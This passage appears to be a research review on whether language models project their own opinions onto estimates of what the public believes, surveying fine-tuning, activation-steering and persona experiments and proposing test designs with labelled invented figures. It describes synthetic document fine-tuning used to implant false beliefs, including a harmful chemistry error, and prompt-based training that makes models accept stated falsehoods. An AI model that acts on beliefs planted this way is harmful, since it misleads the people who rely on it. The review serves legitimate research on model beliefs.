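A model can also seem to have lost knowledge that it still has. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events, written by GPT-4o from the viewpoint of a person who felt either incapable or capable. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version said "I don't know" about three to six times as often. When that option wasn't available, the two versions gave about the same number of correct answers. Factual survey questions should therefore require a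 number rather than allow "I don't know".

A large set of articles praising the four-day week is itself evidence that the policy is popular, so a model trained on them may raise its estimate of public support without projecting its own stance. One solution is to rate each training sentence by how strongly it implies that the policy is popular. In a similar audit, Wu and colleagues rated each training sentence by how easily a reader could infer the belief behind it, then trained separate copies of a model on the more and less revealing halves. The less revealing half changed other kinds of answer at least as much as the more revealing half did, relative to each half's effect on the kind of answer the model was trained to give.

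The experimenter could also vary the stance and the claim about public opinion separately. In this invented example, four copies of a model, one for each combination, learn to support or oppose the four-day week from text that also says most people support or oppose it. The table shows their estimates of public support.

| | Text says most people agree | Text says most people disagree |
|---|---|---|
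| Copy supports the policy | 72 | 48 |
| Copy opposes the policy | 66 | 42 |

The statements about the public change the estimate by 24 points, and the model's own stance changes it by 6. If the supporting and opposing copies' stances are 50 points apart, the slope is 6/50, again 0.12. An experimenter who trained only the supporting copy with the statement that most people disagree would have seen the estimate fall from the original 55 to 48, and might have concluded that the model doesn't project.

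Changing a model's stance may also give it a new persona. Graham and colleagues think their models inferred an ideological identity from the economics answers. A model that now speaks as a conservative might estimate public opinion as it predicts a conservative would, and so show the false consensus effect. Experimenters can test for this by repeating the questions with no system prompt, with a standard assistant prompt, and with a prompt describing a nonpartisan polling analyst.

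Wu and colleagues trained their models under a prompt about an ordinary person talking with a counselor. With no prompt or a standard assistant prompt, the effects were 44 to 88 percent as large as under that prompt. If the slope disappeared under the analyst prompt, that would suggest the model had been playing a role. If the slope remained, that explanation would be less likely but still possible, because the training could have changed the character that answers under every prompt.

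The other controls also need repeating under each prompt. At the same strength, Buchan's steering reduced agreement with true statements by 30 percent under a neutral prompt but only 3 percent when the prompt described a casual chat with a friend.

### What the results would mean

If the stance changes and the estimates don't, the model probably doesn't project its own view onto other people much on that subject. How large an effect this rules out depends on how precisely the slope is measured. A slope of 0.00 plus or minus 0.02 would rule out any effect large enough to matter to a city council, but a margin of 0.20 would not.

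If the estimates for all groups move by the same amount, the model may be projecting its stance onto everyone, or something more general may have changed. For example, the model might now treat the policy as obviously sensible and predict that any reasonable person would support it. Wu and colleagues found a similar shift when they asked their models about the models themselves, a man called Sam, and Jordan, who never appeared in the training text. The answers changed by similar amounts for all three. This shows that training affected the models' judgments about other people, but not that the models based those judgments on their own new answers.

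The evidence of projection would be stronger if estimates moved more for groups that resemble the model, since by Dawes's argument one's own view is most informative about similar people. A general lean or a change in tone wouldn't normally produce this pattern. The experimenter should decide in advance which groups count as similar, perhaps by comparing the original model's answers on other subjects with each group's survey answers. The groups should also start with similar estimates and be equally familiar to the model. Otherwise the estimate of employers' support might move less than the estimate for union members only because the training data included more polls of employers.

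Estimates can also move without becoming less accurate on average. Suppose a model's estimate is 10 points too low for one policy and 10 points too high for another. If a change in stance raises both by 6 points, the errors become 4 and 16, and the average is still 10. The model is projecting, but a researcher who checked only its average accuracy would see no difference. A large fall in accuracy could also come from lost knowledge rather than projection. Accuracy therefore can't replace the slope as a measure of projection.

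### Shallow changes and unaltered models

A model may report a new stance without acting on it. Kocielnik and colleagues used vectors to steer four models towards or away from taking risks. Vectors based on descriptions of people's personalities changed how the models described themselves in 31 of 40 tests. In another 40 tests, on two gambling tasks, these vectors never changed the models' choices. Vectors based on the models' own choices changed their behavior in all 16 tests but had only weak effects on their self-descriptions.

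A slope of zero could therefore mean that the intervention changed the model's answer about itself but not the disposition that influences its estimates. Experimenters can check this by testing whether the new stance appears beyond that answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models used implanted facts in related tasks, defended them when challenged, and represented them internally as they represent true statements. Facts stated in a prompt often influenced related tasks, but models abandoned them when challenged. Facts implanted by synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents written as if the fact were true, often passed all three tests, except when they contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

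The first two tests can be adapted for opinions. An experimenter could ask the model to draft a staffing plan for a small company and see whether it proposes a four-day week, then argue against the policy for several turns. If the stance doesn't persist, a slope of zero is weak evidence about whether the model projects the views it holds more firmly.

The slope may also fail to describe the unaltered model. The original stance developed alongside everything else the model learned, while the new one may come from a few hundred examples and have less influence on other answers. Alternatively, the intervention could create a link between stance and prediction. A model that usually says it has no opinions may not rely on any when it estimates public support, but it might start to do so after it is trained to express opinions.

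The correlation test can partly check the slope. The test's regression coefficient for the unaltered model includes any projection, and a common cause usually increases it, so the coefficient should normally be at least as large as the slope. A coefficient of 0.30 would be consistent with a slope of 0.12. If the coefficient were close to zero, with stable stance answers and several hundred questions, a slope of 0.12 would more likely be a product of the intervention.

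## Changing a model's views by fine-tuning

A search found no study in which researchers changed a model's political or moral opinion by fine-tuning, or implanted one with synthetic documents, and then asked the model what share of the public, experts or other AI models holds that opinion. In the closest experiments, researchers changed a model's views and then examined the characters it played, the reactions it expected from named strangers, or its own answers to other questions.

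### Debates between simulated partisans

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had models play Republicans and Democrats debating gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A model first wrote life stories for 40 characters from each party, including their positions on these topics. A third participant, the "Default" agent, was told only "You are an American." Before each debate and after each round, the researchers asked every agent to rate how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. They left the ratings out of the conversation so that the agents couldn't react to them. They ran each debate 40 times with different characters and averaged the ratings.

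In debates run on GPT-3.5, the partisan agents' ratings drifted towards those of the Default agent, which stayed steady. The Default agent leaned Democratic on every topic except illegal immigration, so the Republican agents' ratings usually moved the most. The drift also occurred when the Default agent took no part, even when two Republican agents debated only each other. Like-minded people tend instead to become more polarized, as groups of only Labour or only Conservative supporters did in an English experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

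The drift might have come from the model's leanings or from something about debates, such as a tendency to write conversations in which people find common ground. To find out, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the leanings of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They wrote 10 questions about politics, had a model generate 90 more, and had Mistral answer each question 20 times as a partisan character. They then trained Mistral on these 2,000 answers, which took less than 10 minutes on one graphics card, and repeated the debates with the same life stories.

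After training on Republican answers, all three agents, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect.

The table shows how the Default agent rated racism at the end of a debate, along with scores on two general tests. A higher rank lets the training adjust more numbers, which allows a bigger change.

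| Version of Mistral 7B | Rating of racism (0–10) | Common-sense test (HellaSwag) | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 83.6% | 59.0% |
| Republican answers, rank 16 | 5.1 | 81.8% | 57.6% |
| Republican answers, rank 64 | 4.3 | 81.2% | 56.3% |
| Republican answers, rank 128 | 2.5 | 79.7% | 54.3% |
| Republican answers, rank 256 | 1.9 | 73.8% | 48.6% |
| Preference training, rank 8 | 0.4 | 81.4% | 57.0% |

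In ordinary fine-tuning, test scores fell as the model moved further towards the Republican view. Preference training, which taught the model to favor answers from the Republican set over answers from the Democratic one, moved the rating furthest and lowered each test score by only about 2 points. It therefore looks like the better tool for measuring a projection slope.

Taubenfeld and colleagues conclude that simulated characters follow the model's inherent biases. Their experiment is good evidence that a life story in the prompt doesn't fully override what the model learned in training, but much weaker evidence of projection.

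One problem is that the "default" was itself a persona. A model told "You are an American" might rate racism at 8.4 because it predicts that a typical American in a debate would do so. The researchers didn't ask the model for a rating without assigning it a character, so they never measured its own stance. The partisans' ratings were also role-play. An agent playing a Republican rated the problem in character, in the middle of an argument, whereas a forecast would answer the question "How serious a problem do Republicans think racism is?" The researchers modeled their rating questions on a Pew survey, so they could have checked such forecasts against real answers.

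The training could also have changed the characters directly. It taught Mistral to answer political questions as a Republican would, and the model may have then done the same when playing any character. The Democrat's ratings would then fall along with the Default agent's, without either depending on the other. Training one copy on each party's answers rules out an effect of fine-tuning in general, but it doesn't rule out this direct effect on the characters.

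A researcher could run a better test on the six versions of Mistral by asking each one, with no character assigned, for its own rating of racism and for the percentage of Americans who consider racism a serious problem. If the model projects its own view onto Americans, its estimate should fall steadily as its own rating falls. If the estimate changed only in the rank 256 version, which lost more than 10 points on the knowledge test, lost knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

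### Later debate studies

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) repeated the debates with five other models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. They replaced the broad topics with specific questions, such as whether gun ownership laws should be stricter, and covered abortion instead of racism. They also had a separate model score each speech from 1 to 7 rather than asking the agents to rate themselves.

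The Republican agents again tended to move towards the neutral agent, while the neutral and Democrat agents mostly stayed where they were, so the drift is not limited to the older models or to self-ratings. The judge was Mistral 7B, whose own leanings could have affected the scores. There were exceptions, such as the Llama debates on gun control, where the Republican first softened and then became more opposed than before.

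When two members of the same party debated alone, they rarely became more extreme, as in the earlier study. But Bandaru and colleagues noticed that when both were Republicans, one typically abandoned its persona and argued the other side. When a neutral agent joined, the partisans did become more extreme on some topics, Republicans on illegal immigration and Democrats on gun violence and abortion. This suggests that part of the drift comes from the format. Debates require disagreement, so a model writing one between two Republicans may make one of them argue the other side. Taubenfeld and colleagues had found no significant difference when they called the exchange a "conversation," so the word "debate" alone can't explain the drift.

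Bandaru and colleagues did no fine-tuning, but they ran some debates with different models behind the agents. The neutral agent didn't side with whichever partisan ran on the same model. This doesn't test projection either, since the agents were playing characters and nobody asked them to predict anyone's views.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (November 2026) found that models from several families adopted the positions of left-leaning users more readily than those of right-leaning users, even when the researchers varied the user's position separately from the user's ideology. Fine-tuning on different political material could substantially change whose positions the models adopted. The study measured the positions the models themselves took, not their estimates of what other people think.

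### Beliefs about oneself, Sam and Jordan

The experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer because they asked the models about other people. For each of six beliefs about oneself (worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable), GPT-4o wrote 342 or 343 short reactions to everyday events. Each training example gave a situation and a question such as "What went through your mind?", followed by a reply from someone who held the belief. Only the replies differed across the six beliefs. They trained a separate version of each of ten models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on each belief.

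The researchers tested the models on a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each of its 96 situations had a question and six possible replies, one for each belief, and the researchers recorded which reply the model gave the highest probability. The training had covered only immediate reactions, while 60 of the questions were about general descriptions of oneself, rules for living, ways of coping, what one notices or remembers, and why things happen.

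Before training, the models chose the reply for any given belief on an average of 16.7 percent of these 60 questions. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief on 31 to 41 percent. The increase ranged from 14.4 points in the smallest model to 23.9 in the largest. A general shift toward gloomier or sunnier replies doesn't fully explain the increase, because when a trained model picked a reply with the same tone as its training, it picked the trained belief about half the time. Random choice among the three beliefs with that tone would have produced the trained belief a third of the time.

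Wu and colleagues also trained three of the models on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations. This alone made the models choose the "worthy" reply 14 to 24 points more often, perhaps because neutral replies sound composed. Training on "worthy" replies added 5 to 17 points beyond that, so a comparison with the original model alone would have greatly overstated its effect. Training on each of the other five beliefs also had a larger effect than neutral training in every comparison.

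The researchers gave the same three models a third-person version of the questionnaire, which asked how Sam or Jordan would react. They also trained further versions of the models on the same sentences presented as Sam's thoughts ("Sam thought: ..."). Jordan did not appear in any training text. The table shows how far each kind of training shifted the models' answers about themselves.

| Model | Trained on own replies | Trained on Sam's thoughts | Interaction |
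|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 points | 16.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2 points | 15.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.9 points | 15.4 points | 3.4 points |

The interaction measures how specific the new belief was to the person whose reactions the model had learned. For example, if training on Sam's thoughts moved the answers about Sam 2 points more than the answers about the model, and training on the model's own replies moved the answers about Sam 1.8 points less than the answers about the model, the interaction would be 3.8 points. All three interactions were statistically significant but small compared with the overall shifts. Whichever text a model had learned from, the shifts in its answers about itself, Sam and Jordan were within 2.4 points of one another.

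If the models were projecting, their new answers about themselves would have caused their new answers about Sam and Jordan. The results after training on the models' own replies fit this explanation. The results after training on Sam's thoughts fit it less well, because that training changed the models' answers about themselves by at least three quarters as much as training on their own replies did. The models could have generalized from themselves to others in one case and from Sam to themselves in the other, but a simpler explanation is that they learned one pattern of how people react and applied it to everyone, including themselves.

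Dawes's argument gives a benchmark for how much a model should generalize. Someone with very little prior knowledge (a + b = 2) who learns how Sam tends to react should change their expectations of Jordan only a third as much as their expectations of Sam, because Sam is only one person. The models in this experiment treated the two as almost interchangeable, changing their expectations of Jordan more than 80 percent as much as their expectations of Sam.

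Fine-tuning may have made certain sentences more likely in any context, rather than teaching the model something about people. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wu and colleagues measured how probable each reply was after the bare prompt "Say something." and subtracted this from the reply's score on the questionnaire. The shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the change in this model was therefore a general increase in the probability of certain sentences, which would explain why the answers about Jordan changed so much. The correction may remove too much, since a person convinced that they are useless might well mention it when asked to say something. Even so, it makes a general shift in the model the best explanation for most of the Sam and Jordan results.

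The training did affect more than the choice of sentences. The "incapable" models overused "I don't know" on factual questions, although the phrase appeared in only 4 of their 343 training replies. In behavioral tests, models trained on the "unlovable" replies expected worse treatment from other people than models trained on the "lovable" ones did, although the other negative beliefs had nearly as large an effect. This differs from the false consensus effect, in which a model would project its own belief and expect other people to feel unlovable too.

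Sam and Jordan are also invented, so there is no correct answer about how they would react. But the study could have included a test with a correct answer, because 515 Chinese adults filled in a shorter version of the questionnaire and chose a negative reply about 21 percent of the time. The researchers could have asked each trained model to estimate that figure. If the "worthless" version had estimated 40 percent and the "worthy" version 15, the model's prediction about a real population would have changed with its view of itself, and the researchers could have said which version was more accurate.

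### How synthetic documents implant a belief

Wu and colleagues trained their models on conversation, whereas synthetic document fine-tuning uses text that resembles a model's original training data. In their version of the method, Slocum and colleagues begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which some claim is true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. It generates ideas for each kind, writes the documents in full, then criticizes and revises them.

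The researchers mix about 40,000 of these synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the text. Each synthetic document opens with a tag that the model isn't trained to produce. Without the tag and the web pages, a trained model tends to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions. Training on many different documents worked better than training on paraphrases of the original description.

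The trained models apply such claims widely. A model that has learned the false baking temperature of 450°F uses it when writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims and tested them in many ways, but they didn't report asking the models what share of bakers or the public believes cakes need 450°F.

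If a model is fine-tuned on documents that assert a factual claim, its answer to whether experts accept that claim would be hard to interpret, for two reasons. The documents imply that experts accept the claim, just as articles praising a four-day week imply that it is popular. A model that believes the claim could also reasonably expect experts to agree, because experts usually get the facts right. Using opinions on policy instead of factual claims largely avoids the second problem. To avoid the first, the documents would have to describe only the model's opinion, for instance by reporting that a particular AI system favors a four-day week in a country where the public is divided.

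A recent variant would reduce the training needed for such experiments. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents about many different facts, each time with the relevant fact stated in the system prompt. The aim was for the model to treat any fact stated there as true, without further training. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model gave up the facts more easily when challenged than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. An experimenter could use the method to add or remove a stance by editing the system prompt, without changing the weights.

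### Teaching a model what "Qwen3" believes

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a 2026 research note, describes an experiment that did use documents about an AI system's beliefs, but in the opposite direction. The documents were about the model being tested, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The researchers changed what it said "Qwen3" believes and checked whether its own answers changed to match.

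The experiment tested whether a chatbot speaking as its usual character predicts what that character would say, including its mistakes. The alternative was that there is no separate predictor, so the chatbot would answer with everything it knows. The researchers wrote about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 holds a false belief, and that the belief is false. One set said that Qwen3 thinks a certain enzyme uses magnesium, when it really uses zinc. The documents described the mistake but contained no demonstrations of it for the model to imitate.

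After training, the researchers asked the model eight questions about Qwen3's supposed mistake and eight about the subject itself. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer expressed the belief in question. They repeated the test under five conditions. One system prompt told the model it was Qwen3, and a longer one did the same in the style of a commercial chatbot. A third told it to role-play Qwen3 as accurately as possible. The two controls were a prompt telling it that it was Claude, Anthropic's model, and no system prompt.

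Under all five prompts, the trained model reported that Qwen3 was mistaken. But it made the mistake itself more often when the prompt identified it as Qwen3 than when the prompt identified it as Claude or gave it no name. The role-play prompt had the strongest effect.

| Claims about what Qwen3 believes | Did the model assert them as Qwen3? |
|---|---|
| Harmless errors about obscure biochemistry | Moderately often in three cases, rarely in a fourth |
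| The Great Wall of China is visible from space | Yes, but just as often when told it was Claude |
| Harmful errors, such as that a toxic nickel compound forms only in industrial heat | Much less often |

The researchers also tried putting the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them. The model then attributed the false belief to Qwen3 but did not adopt it under any system prompt. They acknowledge that this test was crude, since a user gave the model many strange documents about itself and then asked a question on the same subject.

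The researchers regard the experiment as a negative result. They had thought it plausible that the model would adopt the false beliefs much more strongly, and they conclude that it is mostly well described as being Qwen3, with some tendency to predict what Qwen3 would say. They also think the remaining effect may be role-play, with the model taking "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave like the Qwen3 in the documents. To check, they propose training the identity into the weights and then removing the system prompt. The effect was also weaker when the model reasoned before answering. It then needed more than 3,000 training steps to reach the level of false belief it reached within 500 steps when it answered immediately.

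These results show that a model's own answer can follow an opinion it attributes to the character it has been told to be. They don't show that a model adopts the views it attributes to other people. When the prompt said that it was Claude, the model could state that Qwen3 believed in magnesium and still answer "zinc" itself. This was an easy case because the documents stated both what Qwen3 believed and what was true, so the model didn't have to estimate either. Projection is more likely when a model has to guess.

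Researchers could adapt the design to test that. The documents would describe Qwen3 as supporting the four-day week but would not mention public opinion. The researchers would then ask the model to estimate public support under the Qwen3 prompt and under the Claude prompt. Both answers would come from the same weights, so the model would have learned from the same poll results and the same general tone in each case. A higher estimate under the Qwen3 prompt would suggest that the estimate depends on the stance of the character giving it. It would not show whether the model was imitating a character who projects its views onto others.

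A policy opinion might also produce a clearer result than a scientific error. One commenter on the note pointed out that developers train models not to state falsehoods, and that this training could hide any tendency to follow the character. The commenter suggested testing preferences such as favorite colors or political views, which developers are less likely to have suppressed.

The researchers also found that training on a new fact made the model more confident, but not more accurate, about other facts it had not yet learned. A model trained on synthetic documents may likewise give bolder estimates of public opinion, which could be mistaken for projection.

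### Retrained values and judgments of other people

In the other studies that fine-tune opinions, including those by Terry and by Graham and colleagues, researchers asked mainly for the model's own views. Nie and colleagues, who trained models to rate one personal value low, also tested how the models judged other people's behavior.

Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the person who refused. They measured how far probability moved towards the expected verdict, compared with the control copy. Across 2,838 posts, the average gain was 5.1 percent for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 percent for Qwen3 8B.

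The averages hide large differences between values. Lowering Qwen's rating of security produced a 60.7 percent gain on posts about security. Lowering the rating of conformity changed all three models' answers to the original survey questions but moved their judgments slightly in the wrong direction.

The verdicts are the models' own moral judgments of strangers, not predictions of how other people would judge them. To test for projection, the researchers could also have asked the same models what most readers of the forum would say. Comparing those answers with the readers' real verdicts could have shown whether the retrained models had become less accurate at predicting them, and whether their errors leaned towards their new values.

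### Post-training and predictions of real choices

Companies also change their models' stances on a large scale whenever they post-train them. Researchers have tested how well models predict people before and after this training, without measuring the models' own stances.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each pair being the same model before and after post-training. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as whether to accept an offer in a bargaining game or trust a seller who might be lying. The version without post-training predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Asking the post-trained versions to predict what a human would do didn't help. In bargaining and price negotiation, they still predicted worse in 105 of 108 comparisons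 when asked this way, and in 92 of 97 when told to act as an outside observer.

The post-trained versions did better in simpler situations. They won about four times as many comparisons as they lost on single-round games, and about twice as many on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes predictions towards what people ought to do. Such predictions are accurate when people act as textbooks prescribe, but fail when people retaliate or hold grudges.

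Projection could produce this pattern. If post-training makes a model more cooperative or more rational, and the model predicts that people will choose as it would, its predictions will miss the effect of their grudges. But post-training could also change the predictions directly, as in the earlier comparison of models before and after instruction tuning. Shapira and colleagues recorded only the models' predictions, not what the models would have chosen themselves.

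*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that models match human behavior less well after post-training in nearly every direct comparison, and that the gap has grown across generations of Qwen models. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Suh and others, which found that post-trained models were much worse than the original models at predicting opinions when given no examples.

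These pairs are hard to use as a test of projection because a model without post-training has no settled character whose choices could be elicited. The test would require both versions' own choices, to check whether the predictions had changed with them.

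## Changing a model's views by steering its activations

Activation steering can change a model's stance for a single conversation without retraining. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses it to shift political answers in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. However, a search of recent papers found no experiment in which researchers steered a model's political stance or values and then asked it to estimate public opinion. The closest studies either steered something other than a policy opinion or measured something other than an estimate of what people think.

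### Building a steering vector and adding it

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, h, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. An experimenter who wanted a vector for supporting the four-day week would:

1. Write many pairs of prompts that differ only in stance, such as "I support a four-day week" and "I oppose a four-day week."
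2. Run the model on each prompt and record h at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average h over the supporting prompts, and separately over the opposing ones.
4. Subtract the second average from the first to get the steering vector, v.

Kocielnik and colleagues describe this difference between averages as the de facto standard. When the model later answers a new question, the experimenter replaces h at the chosen layer with

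h' = h + αv

and the remaining layers work from h'. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model towards opposition. If h had only three numbers, and the averages were (2, 5, 1) for support and (2, 1, 3) for opposition, v would be (0, 4, −2). With α = 0.5, an h of (1, 3, 2) would become (1, 5, 1).

The difference between averages doesn't always give the best direction. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The difference between averages correctly ranked a random pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, about 72 percent of the time, while a direction trained to separate the parties did so about 94 percent of the time. Tam steered at layer 18 because the direction was still forming in earlier layers, and a change at the last layer would have had no later layers to affect.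 *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) instead learns a separate vector for each of several political dimensions, which would suit changing one opinion while leaving the rest alone.

Tam's vector often changed the model's position. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a more equitable system. When steered right, it described the policy as a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed the phrase to a Republican congressman. But steering in either direction produced opposition to repealing Obamacare, and steering left on expanding the Supreme Court produced an invented quotation from Barack Obama calling the expansion a "grave threat." Because the vector came from politicians' tweets, it may reflect a party's style and spokespeople as well as its opinions. A model steered with it might similarly invent a poll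 when asked about public support.

### From a steered stance to a population estimate

To measure a projection slope, the experimenter would steer the model at several strengths and ask in separate conversations for its own view and its estimate of the public's view. The figures below are invented. The control vector changes the model's opinion on an unrelated subject and leaves its support for the four-day week at 30.

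| α | Own support for a four-day week | Estimate with stance vector | Estimate with control vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 51 | 54 |
| 0 | 30 | 55 | 55 |
| 1 | 50 | 59 | 56 |
| 2 | 70 | 63 | 57 |

Each unit of α raises the model's own support by 20 points and its estimate by 4. The control accounts for 1 of those 4 points, so the slope is 3/20, or 0.15.

Steering has some advantages over fine-tuning here. Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly, and the experimenter can test several strengths without training a separate copy of the model for each. Steering also avoids training documents that might suggest the policy is popular, although carelessly written contrast prompts could introduce the same suggestion into the vector.

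The main disadvantage of steering is that the experimenter usually adds the vector v at every token, including those where the model predicts other people's views. Fine-tuning also affects every token, but a fine-tuned model can learn to treat "Do you support it?" and "What share of adults support it?" differently, whereas steering adds the same v to both.

A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose the later layers compute the model's stance as a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w_s, and its estimate as another weighted sum, with weights w_p. Adding αv changes the stance by α(w_s · v) and the estimate by α(w_p · v), so

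slope = (w_p · v) / (w_s · v)

If these two products are 20 and 3, the slope is 0.15, even though the estimate does not depend on the stance. The slope arises because the vector also contains a small component that raises estimates, such as the idea that the policy is popular or a preference for large numbers. Real models are less linear than this, but their vectors can also carry extra content.

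One remedy is to remove that content from the steering vector v. The experimenter could build a second vector from prompts such as "Most people support a four-day week" and "Most people oppose it," scale it to length 1 to get u, and steer with v − (v · u)u. This removes the direct push on the estimate, but later layers can still raise the estimate because the stance has changed. Removing the u component from h at every layer would go too far, since it could also delete the effect of projection.

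Kocielnik and colleagues used this kind of subtraction in their study of risk-taking, and it changed their conclusions. Vectors built from instructions to take or avoid risks had seemed to change the models' gambling choices. After the researchers removed directions for surface cues, such as choosing larger quantities, only 32 percent of that effect remained.

The same study suggests that a model may not have a single stance to steer. The vectors that changed how models described their attitude to risk were almost at right angles to those that changed their choices. Each kind kept 92 to 102 percent of its effect after the researchers removed its overlap with the other. When they combined one of each with opposite signs, the model reported one attitude and acted on the opposite one in 69 to 89 percent of combinations. An estimate of public opinion might depend more on the disposition behind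 the model's choices than on its stated view, so an experimenter should try vectors built from both.

### Whether models keep self and other apart

If a model represented its own view and other people's views in the same way, no vector could change one without changing the other. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did early work on this question with two small models that are now well out of date. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other.

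The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, to tell whether a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" was true and whether Noor believed it. In Mistral 7B, many parts of the model carried information about whether the statement was true. Far fewer carried information about Noor's belief, but probes on the best of these, in the middle layers, classified it correctly more than 80 percent of the time.

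They then steered the model while it answered questions about what characters like Noor believed. The most effective direction pushed the model towards "the character believes this, but it is false."

| Direction added to Mistral 7B | Correct when the character knows the facts | Correct when the character is mistaken | Correct on both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
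| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards the character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from what is true | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Character believes it, but it is false | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The last column matters most, because a model that always answered as if characters were mistaken would do well in the middle column without understanding anything. Mistral improved on both measures. The other model, DeepSeek 7B, rose from 47 to 74 percent accuracy when the character was mistaken, but fell from 73 to 63 percent when the character knew the facts. The share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed, going from 37 to 38 percent. Steering seems to have changed which answer DeepSeek gave more often, with little improvement in its ability to tell the two situations apart.

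*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a follow-up study that found models represent beliefs more reliably when they are larger and instruction-tuned. However, irrelevant changes to the prompt affected the models' representations of other people's beliefs, while their representations of what was true stayed fairly stable. Steering might therefore disturb a model's representation of the public's views more easily than its representation of what is true.

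These experiments concern facts, and the "own" belief is only what a reader of the story would know. Noor's mistake is stated or clearly implied in the story, whereas a model has to estimate how many adults support a four-day week. The results show that models can represent someone else's belief separately from the truth, but not that a model's policy opinions stay out of its estimates of other people's views.

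In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer that someone supposedly believed. All seven agreed with the wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed the belief to the user ("I believe") than to a third person ("they believe"). In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the two kinds of prompt were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

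But the "I" in these prompts is the user, so the result shows that a model distinguishes a user's opinion from a third party's. Neither is the model's own opinion. The difference could also reflect the answers the model was about to give, since the two kinds of prompt led to different answers and the last layer comes just before the output.

The near-zero cosine is weak evidence that the original activations were perpendicular, because Wang and colleagues calculated it after principal component analysis, which compresses the data and normally subtracts the overall average first. Subtracting the average from just two equal-sized groups puts them on exactly opposite sides of zero, with a cosine of −1, however similar they were originally. This may explain why, in another comparison, "I believe" with and without a claim of expertise had cosines of −0.96 to −1.00.

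A model could project its own stance onto other people even if the two directions were truly perpendicular. Steering along one direction wouldn't directly change the other at that layer, but later layers could still use the model's stance to compute its estimate of other people's views. Perpendicular directions would make the experiment easier to interpret, because any remaining effect on the estimate would be easier to attribute to the stance.

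### One vector under different personas

An experimenter might build a steering vector with no persona in the prompt and then apply it while asking the model what Republicans or Democrats think. This could be a problem, because Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) found in *Persona Perspectives* that the same kind of steering has different side effects depending on whose perspective the model has adopted.

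They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as either an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. For each persona, they built 33 axes from pairs of opposites such as good and bad, soft and hard, or feminine and masculine. They then steered along one axis while the model judged words on another. For example, they might steer the model towards "hard" and ask whether it associates "lawyer" more with "good" or "bad." Using each of the 33 axes to steer and each of the other 32 to judge gives 1,056 combinations, and they averaged the effects over 1,000 words.

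The relationships between the axes depended on the persona. Under the conservative persona, "hard" pointed partly in the direction of "good," while under the liberal persona the two axes were almost unrelated. These differences predicted the side effects of steering. Where two axes were more closely aligned under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along one usually had a larger effect on judgments along the other under the liberal persona. The difference in alignment had a correlation of 0.69 with the difference in side effects, so it accounts for nearly half of the variation. Each persona's side effects also correlated more strongly with the alignments between its own axes (0.59 and 0.74) than with those of the opposite persona (0.44 and 0.57).

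This could create a misleading pattern in a projection experiment. Suppose a vector for supporting the four-day week raises the estimate for Democrats by 9 points and for Republicans by 2. The vector might simply lie closer to "popular" when the model is considering Democrats. But if the unsteered model's views resemble those of Democrats, the result would look like the strongest evidence of projection, which is a larger effect on the more similar group.

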